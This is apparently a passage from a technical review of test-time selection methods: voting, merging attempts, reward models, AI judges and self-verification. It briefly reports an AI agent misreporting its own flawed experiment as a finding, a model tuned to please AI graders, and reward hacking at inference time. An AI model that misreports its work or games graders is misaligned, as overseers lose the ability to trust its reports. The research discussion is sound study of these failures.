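If a model gives the same answer every time, no method of choosing among its attempts can help. Hu's GPQA-Diamond test, mentioned in the first section, came close to this. Of 594 sets of five attempts from Qwen3.6-35B, 87.5% were unanimous. The first attempt was right 47.6% of the time. Majority voting did worse, at 46.0%, and an oracle reached only 50.7%.

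The first answer was already right in 283 sets, while only 18 sets had a wrong first answer and a right one later. AI judges therefore had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. A judge from the same model family fixed 5 answers and spoiled 15, and a smaller model from another family fixed 6 and spoiled 20.

Bahuguna got very different results on the same 198 questions. Qwen2.5-7B was right at least once in 64 attempts on about 95% of them, against 34% for a single attempt. Lucky guessing among four options would produce much of that, and 64 attempts give far more chances than five. Weaker models also don't always vary more. When Hu repeated the test with Qwen3.5-9B, which is weaker than the 35B model, 94.4% of the sets were unanimous and an oracle gained only 0.7 points.

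A model that gains little on one benchmark can gain much more on another. The same Qwen3.6-35B gained nearly 12 points from an oracle on LiveCodeBench. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark for agents, five attempts instead of one raised the score of GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.9. The gap between one attempt and the best of several depends on the task, the model and the sampling setup. An evaluator who changes any of these, including the temperature setting that controls how random the output is, has to measure the gap again.

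### Oracles scored on the attempts they chose from

Some oracle gains are partly a measurement artefact. Bahuguna asked how much a user could gain by knowing the best number of attempts to vote over for each question. The oracle here picks whichever of seven vote sizes, from 1 to 64, has the highest accuracy on that question, rather than picking a correct attempt. It scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, which is 14 and 17 points above a single attempt.

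These figures are too high because the oracle chooses the vote size using the same attempts it is scored on. Suppose two vote sizes each have a true accuracy of 50% on some question, but by chance one scores 55% and the other 45%. The oracle picks the first and is scored at 55%, although that vote size would average 50% on new attempts.

*Cross-validation* corrects for this by choosing the vote size on one set of attempts and scoring it on another. Bahuguna split each question's 64 attempts into random halves 500 times. For vote sizes up to 32, this lowered the oracle's score from 46.1% to 43.9% for Qwen and from 40.7% to 38.1% for Llama. The method can't test a vote over all 64 attempts, because none would be left to score on, but a further check suggested that the full overstatement was 4 to 5 points. Bahuguna's corrected estimate of the reachable gain is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11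 to 14 for Llama. This estimate still assumes that someone can use the answer key to find the best vote size for each question.

Coverage computed with the estimator from the first section doesn't have this statistical bias, but it does give credit for choosing with hindsight. So does the score of an oracle that chooses among models. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their successes are independent, at least one model succeeds about 65% of the time. A user who must choose one model before seeing any answers succeeds 10% of the time, however well they know the models.

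### Plans, designs and programs

Voting helps little with long answers, because two good answers are rarely identical. Two working programs can differ in every line, so a vote on their text usually produces no winner, and Hu treats such a vote as little more than a fallback. A user can instead run the programs on the same inputs and vote on the outputs. This doesn't work for a research plan or an engineering design, which has no output to compare until somebody carries it out.

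Voting on each step of a long task has a similar problem. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that used websites by proposing several next actions at each step and taking the most common one. On one benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with twenty, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

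### Merging several attempts into one

A model can read several attempts and write a new answer instead of choosing one of them. This works for long answers, and it can combine useful parts of different attempts. The merged answer can also be right when every attempt was wrong, so coverage is no longer an upper limit on accuracy.

The simplest way to merge the attempts is to put them all into one prompt, but this is impossible when each is a record of hundreds of steps. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) instead gave the merging model tools to look up final answers, search the records and read selected passages. They tested it on six web-search and research tasks, with eight attempts per question. The average score rose from 30.0 to 47.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash, from 40.2 to 55.8 for Qwen3.5-122B and from 44.0 to 57.3 for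 MiniMax-M2.5. Merging added about 6% to the cost of the eight attempts.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard factual questions that require long web searches, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 27% with one attempt, 33% with voting and 56% with merging. Coverage was 59%, so merging recovered about 90% of the oracle's gain. This is a favourable case, since the records contain the web pages that support or contradict each answer. Merging also raised scores on two tasks with long written answers, where voting was impossible. But an AI judge marked those answers against a list of criteria, so an answer could gain marks by collecting good points from several attempts. Such gains don't show that a plan would work in practice, where one bad step can make it fail.

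When merging succeeds, the model may just have solved the problem again. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by giving Qwen3-4B either four earlier attempts to merge or only the original problem. The table shows accuracy on 60 problems from two mathematics competitions, grouped by how many of the four attempts were correct.

| Correct attempts among the four | Merging | Fresh attempt | Majority vote | Oracle |
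|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

When none of the four attempts was correct, merging scored 15.5%, lower than a fresh attempt. The four wrong solutions seem to have misled the model, and most of its wrong answers matched an answer from one of them. Merging looked most useful when exactly one attempt was correct, which is where voting usually fails, but with so few problems its advantage over a fresh attempt was not statistically significant. When two or more attempts were correct, voting did at least as well as merging. The experiment tested one small model, which read shortened versions of the attempts, and larger models may well be better at ignoring bad solutions.

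In *recursive self-aggregation*, described in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), the model starts with a pool of attempts, merges small groups of them into a new pool, then repeats the process with that pool. Errors can build up because a bad solution that survives one round influences the next. Buvanesh and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the starting pool grew. They reversed the decline by having the model score the attempts in small random groups, which improved results on programming tasks by 11 points.

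## Reward models and AI judges as selectors

A verifier that scores each attempt can pick a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, which a majority vote can't do. The verifier can be a *reward model*, which is trained to score attempts, or an *AI judge*, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether an attempt is correct or which of several is best. Both can handle proofs, plans and other long answers, where voting fails. But both make mistakes, and taking the top score among many attempts tends to select the ones they overrate most.

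### How a reward model learns to score

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early reward model to choose among solutions to GSM8K problems. They had a model from the GPT-3 family write many solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained the reward model to predict those marks from the text. For a new problem, the first model writes many solutions, the reward model scores them, and the user takes the highest-scoring one.

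Many newer reward models learn from comparisons instead. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, collected solutions by ten models to 32,000 mathematics problems and threw out the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong. They then trained a small model to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem. If a correct solution scores r₁ and a wrong one scores r₂, the training method treats

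1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

as the probability that the correct one ranks higher, and adjusts the model to raise it. A lead of 2 points counts as a probability of 88%, and a deficit of 2 points as 12%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 may belong to a good solution on one problem and a bad solution on another. Such a reward model can rank the attempts at a problem, but the user can't tell from the top score whether any attempt is right.

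### Scoring steps and asking a judge

A reward model trained only on final answers also learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A *process reward model* instead scores every step, and the user combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest. A solution with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 then gets 0.1, and the user can see where it probably went wrong. But someone has to label individual steps for training, which takes more work than checking final answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which scoring steps beat scoring results on hard mathematics.

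An AI judge needs no labelled solutions, so a user can apply it to a new task by rewriting the prompt. It can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves and answers that appear in certain positions, while reward models tend to favour long answers.

AI judges that write out their reasoning use a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues compared their reward model with Heimdall, a larger model trained to write out its checks. Checking 32 solutions once each with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing them, while scoring them with the reward model took about 2% as much as writing them. When computation was limited, it was better to generate more attempts and combine the reward model's scores with a vote. Heimdall did better only when a lot of computation was available.

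### Why more attempts can make the choice worse

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the drop to larger searches being more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions for most of their tests. They also got better results from a vote among the top-ranked solutions than from the single top one. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30 did.

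Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. A score reflects both the quality of the attempt and the scorer's error. Among ten attempts, the one with the highest score usually ranks first because of its quality. But thousands of attempts may include a few wrong ones that the scorer overrates so much that they outscore every correct one.

Measuring this in detail requires the true quality of a great many answers, and human labels would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they chose answers with a small model, that model's scores kept rising with the number of attempts, while the large model's scores rose, peaked and fell. The gain in the large model's score closely followed

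gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which errors cancel it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Since d depends on the logarithm of n, it grows very slowly, from 2.23 at 400 attempts to 2.66 at 3,200. If the gain peaked at 400 attempts, it would be only about 4% lower at 3,200 under this formula.

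Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the results for other sizes. Using a larger model to write the answers didn't delay the peak.

### When the decline still happens

Some newer experiments show much sharper falls in accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct make up to 512 attempts per problem and used a public reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

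In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The attempt that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 gave a long, orderly explanation but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. On another problem, the same reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

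Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by subtracting a penalty from the reward score for unfamiliar attempts. They trained a small network on only typical attempts by the same Llama model to predict the reward model's internal representation of an attempt. A large prediction error means an attempt is unlike the typical ones, so its reward score is less trustworthy. The table shows the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 attempts for each way of choosing.

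| Benchmark | Reward model: peak, at 512 | Reward model with penalty: peak, at 512 | Penalty alone: peak, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar attempt and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made selection worse. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The long laundry solution also ignored the required answer format, and 11.5% on MATH-500 is far below this Llama model's usual score, which suggests that many attempts failed because of their format.

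More attempts don't always lower quality. Reddy M and Karmakar analyse selection when quality and scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The selected attempt's expected improvement over an average attempt is then ρ times what a perfect scorer would get from the same number of attempts. With ρ = 0.5, the user gets half the improvement, and needs roughly 3,000 attempts to match what a perfect scorer gets from 16. But in this case expected quality never falls as attempts increase. For it to fall, the scorer must be especially unreliable among the highest scores, which happens when the scores of wrong attempts are more widely spread than those of correct ones.

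Their experiments produced both outcomes. In one, the task was to find a short program built from six possible instructions, and the score depended only on which instructions appeared and in what order. The quality of the selected programs peaked near 512 attempts and had fallen most of the way back by 2,048. In a richer setting with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead. They also tested real AI judges on programs for HumanEval and MBPP problems. As attempts increased, the programs chosen by a weak judge fell further behind those chosen by running the unit tests, while a stronger judge did significantly better.

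Reddy M and Karmakar found attempts that the judge greatly overrated just by searching through ordinary ones. Prompting a model to fool the judge didn't raise the model's scores. Models that have learned to satisfy AI graders may be a harder test for the judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

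Combining scores with votes is a simple way to keep a single overrated attempt from winning on its own. Montgomery and colleagues averaged the scores of all attempts that gave the same answer and subtracted a penalty that was larger for rarer answers. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a single attempt was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 attempts, taking the top score gave 60.8%, a majority vote 66.6%, and the combination 69.1%. On GPQA, the same three methods were closer together, at 63.9%, 63.5% and 65.6%. However, the penalty also counts against a correct answer that appears only once.

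*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies *soft best-of-n*, which picks an attempt at random but favours those with high scores. This limits the harm from overrated attempts but sometimes passes over the best one. Reddy M and Karmakar instead ran the top-scoring programs and retrained the scorer on the results, which almost eliminated the overrating in their small experiments. Their method works only where someone can check whether an attempt succeeded.

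### Why extra judges may not help

One way to use several judges is to accept an attempt when most of them accept it. This can be less reliable than using one judge if the judges tend to accept the same wrong attempts.

Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and each judge accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 40% of the wrong ones. A single judge's precision ceiling is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority of three accepts 97% of correct attempts and 35% of wrong ones. Suppose instead that half of the wrong attempts are plausible and half are obviously wrong, and that each judge accepts 80% of the plausible ones and none of the obvious ones, which is still 40% overall. A majority of three then accepts 90% of the plausible ones, or 45% of all wrong attempts.

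| Judges voting | Precision ceiling, independent mistakes | Precision ceiling, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 73% | 68% |
| Very many | 100% | 67% |

The judges affect the precision ceiling only through f/t, their false acceptance rate divided by their true acceptance rate. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. When three judges share mistakes, the factors are 1.12 for false acceptances and 1.08 for true ones, so their majority vote lowers the ceiling.

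Iyengar checked the condition on verdicts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released. Eight AI judges had given these verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.052, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.026.

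These overall rates meet the condition for a lower ceiling, but they had little practical effect. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems but stayed the same on average, and selected accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. The same judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised selected accuracy by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies and has to measure it on a sample of marked answers.

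### How much combined verifiers recover

A majority vote counts every judge equally, although some are much more accurate than others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers (reward models and AI judges) and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Learning these weights would ordinarily take a large set of marked answers, but Weaver estimates them mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. If their mistakes are independent, accurate verifiers agree with each other often, while a verifier that guesses agrees with the rest only by chance. The method also needs a rough estimate of the share of correct answers, which five to ten marked questions can supply.

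Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct at each question. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU College and MMLU Pro, test general knowledge and reasoning.

| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
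| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver recovered 82% of the oracle's gain over a single attempt. The top-ranked reward model recovered 18%, and the unweighted average of ten reward models 3%. Adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller improvements, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on AIMO 2024, a set of harder competition problems, because so few attempts were correct.

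There are two reasons to be cautious about the 82%. One version of Weaver groups questions by the share of attempts that were actually correct, which a user without the answer key can't know, so any result that relies on this grouping is too optimistic. Weaver's advantage also seems to depend on the questions. Iyengar took the attempt with the highest Weaver score and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for AI judges. On a larger set of 646 GPQA questions, the same method got about 43%, less than a single call to a judge (46% to 49%). The GPQA results are not directly comparable, because the question sets and the versions of Llama differ.

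Weaver scores each attempt separately, without using information from the others. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that scores each attempt in light of all the others. It uses the answering model's internal states at the final answer of every attempt, along with the share of attempts that agree. It can therefore learn how much weight to give agreement, whereas weighted voting uses a fixed rule. On several mathematics benchmarks, the answers it chose from 64 attempts were up to 6% more accurate than those chosen by strong alternatives.

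The verifier is also much faster than GenSelect, in which a language model reads all the attempts and picks the best. It scored 16 attempts in 0.006 seconds, while GenSelect took about 130 seconds. But the verifier needs access to the answering model's internal states, which people using a model only through a chat window don't have. AI judges that compare attempts in pairs don't need that access, and they recovered 78% of the oracle's gain on the software repairs described in the first section.

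### Judging research without an answer key

All of these results come from tasks with an answer key, which lets researchers tell when a verifier is wrong. A research plan has no answer key, and the closest substitute is expert opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% afterwards for preferences they reported holding with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

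The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents, were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Repeated attempts all answer the same question, so someone choosing among them faces the less favourable case.

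Reddy M and Karmakar's result gives a rough idea of what 60% accuracy would mean for best-of-n. If quality and scores follow bell curves, a judge that picks the better of two random proposals 60% of the time gives scores that have a correlation of 0.31 with quality. Taking the top-scoring proposal would then give 31% of the improvement available from a perfect judge, compared with 75% for a judge that is right 77% of the time. Fable 5's margin of error allows anything from zero to 59% of that improvement. Random pairs would also be harder to judge than the pairs in TASTE, which the researchers considered clearly different.

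The researchers' preferences are uncertain evidence of quality because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. One commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to give a considered opinion.

Asking a judge to accept or reject single proposals can work even less well. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts on the same proposals. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal the experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones. If one proposal in ten were sound, at most 10.5% of the proposals accepted with the standard prompt would be sound, and at most 15.7% with the harsher one, compared with 10%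 of proposals picked at random.

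## Whether a model can recognise its own correct attempts

The easiest judge to arrange is the model that wrote the attempts. In *self-verification*, the user asks that model to accept, reject or rank its own answers. The usual argument is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten might still identify which attempt succeeded.

"Checking is easier" can refer to either of two independent claims. One is that an exact check exists and takes far less work than finding the answer. The other is that a particular model is good at telling its right attempts from its wrong ones.

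### Four cases

Multiplication gives a quick, exact check on a proposed factorisation. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the gap becomes enormous for larger numbers. Anyone with a calculator could pick the right factors out of thousands of attempts, but a model without one could get the multiplication wrong.

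The only exact way to check a long proof written in ordinary prose is to read every line. This is much quicker than discovering the proof, but a false step can be hidden in a sentence that looks routine. Rao and colleagues' experts found errors in more than a quarter of the mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had passed.

A model can't work out a fact that has to be recalled. It either has some trace of the fact from training or it doesn't. Recognising the fact can still be easier than recalling it, just as a person who can't remember a name may be able to pick it from a list.

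Nobody can check a plan exactly until somebody carries it out, and judging a plan takes much the same knowledge as writing it. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that doesn't know a limit is too low when setting it may also miss the problem when reading the results.

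*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational cases, such as factorisation, from factual ones. It adds an aesthetic kind, where someone recognises quality they couldn't produce and no objective measure exists. Judging a plan before anyone has tried it partly resembles the aesthetic kind.

### How much self-verification gains

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-verification with checking by other models. It tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to social science. The verifier was the model that wrote the answer, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family. It read the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

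Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the model's single-attempt accuracy. For a single task, in the notation of the success formula,

verifier gain = tp/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s,

where s is the chance that an attempt passes. The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A verifier's overall accuracy doesn't show this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything judges 90% of its answers correctly and gains nothing.

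Lu and colleagues calculate the verifier gain over a whole benchmark, which can exaggerate it. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and almost never solves the rest, and the verifier accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. About half of all the answers are right, compared with two thirds of the accepted ones, so the verifier gain is 17 points. But a user who generates answers to each problem until one passes will still get nearly all of the hard half wrong, so their accuracy stays close to 50%.

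In a test of the measure, 144 pairs of models retried each problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore a good guide to which verifier is better, but not necessarily to how many points it will add.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, checking by another model in the same family gave slightly more, and checking by a model from a different family gave the most. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from checking themselves. They judged answers more accurately overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In both Qwen series, training for reasoning made the models much better at solving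 problems but reduced their gains from self-verification.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to similarity between models. They compared the models' solutions numerically and found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. But some of the advantage of using a verifier from another family may simply reflect the verifier's strength. A strong verifier can solve the problems itself, so it can catch the mistakes of the many weaker models from other families that are included in its average.

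The gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) than on knowledge questions. Matrix multiplication was among the tasks with smaller gains. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, but there is one. Someone can multiply each side of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and compare the results. This check is almost certain to be right, and for large matrices it takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. The models seem to have got little benefit from it.

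### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson and colleagues found that models can often check facts better than they can recall them, but only during part of training. The results on knowledge questions might suggest that they can't. The paper calls this advantage the "generation-verification gap", a different meaning from the two in the first section.

In one study, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. As training went on, they tested whether each model could produce the right answer, accept it when asked, and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to check answers before it learned to produce them, and for a while it could judge the facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. With more training, production usually caught up, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini,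 kept a gap throughout.

Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to produce correct answers collapsed while their ability to check them declined more gradually. When Davidson and colleagues instead changed the answer to a fact and retrained the models on it, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Such a model can't reliably choose between an outdated attempt and a current one.

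GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor check answers about the oldest and least documented events. They could check but not produce answers about somewhat better documented events, and could do both for recent, well-documented ones. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't close the gap between checking and producing.

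For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. With p = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.12, the precision ceiling would be 87%. But the researchers supplied those wrong scores. GPT 5.4 would probably accept more of its own wrong scores, because it would have given them a fairly high probability.

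Another of their tests supports this by showing that more plausible mistakes were harder to catch. The models had to judge whether a song had held a given position in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

This helps reconcile the two studies. Lu and colleagues tested verifiers on mistakes that models had actually made. The knowledge benchmarks they used are also normally multiple-choice tests, where answering already means recognising the right option, so a separate check adds less.

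### Whether models prefer their own work

A model might also favour an answer because it wrote that answer itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a model that favoured its own draft over an employee's could easily discard the better one.

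A model could also make that mistake without favouring its own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a strong preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Other recent studies disagree about the extra preference:

- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own output.
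- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more each judge liked answers from its own model or family than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges. Most of the differences were still positive.
- *M-GATE* (2026) found only a small preference in translation after adjusting for quality, mostly from a Google judge. Its method can't detect a bias that all three of its judges share.
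- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with the length of the answer on programming problems and medical questions. Models tend to rate familiar-looking text highly, but this didn't fully explain the effect.

The direction of the bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume it. Some of the apparent bias is justified. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites work in which strong judges preferred their own answers on checkable tasks mostly because those answers were right.

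When a user has a model rank its own attempts, self-preference has no effect on the order if it raises every score by the same amount. It still does harm when the model accepts or rejects attempts one at a time. In the second section's example, with p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the precision ceiling was 32%. If self-preference raised t to 0.95 and f to 0.2, the ceiling would fall to 20%. A stricter threshold might undo that, but it wouldn't help when the model repeats a mistake while checking and so rates a wrong attempt above a right one.

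### Checking inside a single attempt

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gained so little from judging their own answers partly because they had already checked them. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of attempts by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases don't prove that a useful check followed, but the difference between the families is very large.

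Training can make this kind of checking worthwhile. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to imitate successful worked solutions with letting it write its own attempts and learn from marks that show which were right. Both methods aim to teach the model to use a long answer well. They proved that learning from marks can do better, by a margin that grows with the square root of the permitted length. The proof assumes that the model's attempts vary a good deal in quality and that it has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. Experiments on mathematics problems with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The training uses an answer key, but the user benefits later without one.

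A model can also be trained specifically to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after training to check their own solutions, even small models became much more accurate at it, and also got better at checking another model's solutions. While solving problems, they found and corrected errors partway through more often and made fewer checks that changed nothing. This is the best evidence here against the view that models can't learn to spot their own errors. It is compatible with the findings of Lu and colleagues, whose models had mostly learned to check as a by-product of learning to solve problems.

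Improvement on mathematics problems with known answers may not carry over to open-ended research, where there are no known answers to use in training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents tried to invent a new training method. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, and their best results reached 15% of the improvement from a method that people had devised.

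### What is left for outside selection

Once a model checks its work before answering, its remaining wrong answers are mostly ones that passed the check. Suppose 40% of its drafts on some task are right, and its check accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones. If it keeps drafting until one passes, 67% of its final answers will be right. Repeating the check gains nothing if it makes the same mistakes. A second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of right answers among those it accepts to 86%.

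An outside check can also use information that the model didn't have. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B, having a judge choose from the same attempts with and without access to the rest of the software project. Access raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6% and gap recovery from 24% to 40%.

Asking the same judge many times is a weaker remedy. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that it can work if the judge picks the right attempt from a pair with probability 1/2 + σ, with σ > 0. A majority of r independent votes is then wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.09, the bound guarantees 95% accuracy after about 185 votes. But if the judge picks the wrong attempt in a particular pair more often than the right one, σ is negative for that pair, and more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

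Extra attempts can still help when a model checks its work within each attempt. In Buvanesh and colleagues' test on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gained a good deal from five attempts instead of one. In other cases, picking the correct attempt is no longer the main obstacle. When AI judges chose among eight software repairs by GPT-5.4 nano, 89% of the remaining failures were on tasks where none of the eight repairs was correct. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the oracle score by only 0.2 points.

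A reasoning model may try several approaches and reject some of them within one attempt, so its single-attempt accuracy already includes some selection. Ten attempts by such a model may involve far more searching than ten by a model that answers directly, so a fair comparison would hold total computation constant. The remaining gap between the reasoning model's single-attempt and best-of-n scores is also probably harder to close by self-verification, because it comes from tasks where the model's own checks didn't prevent every failure.

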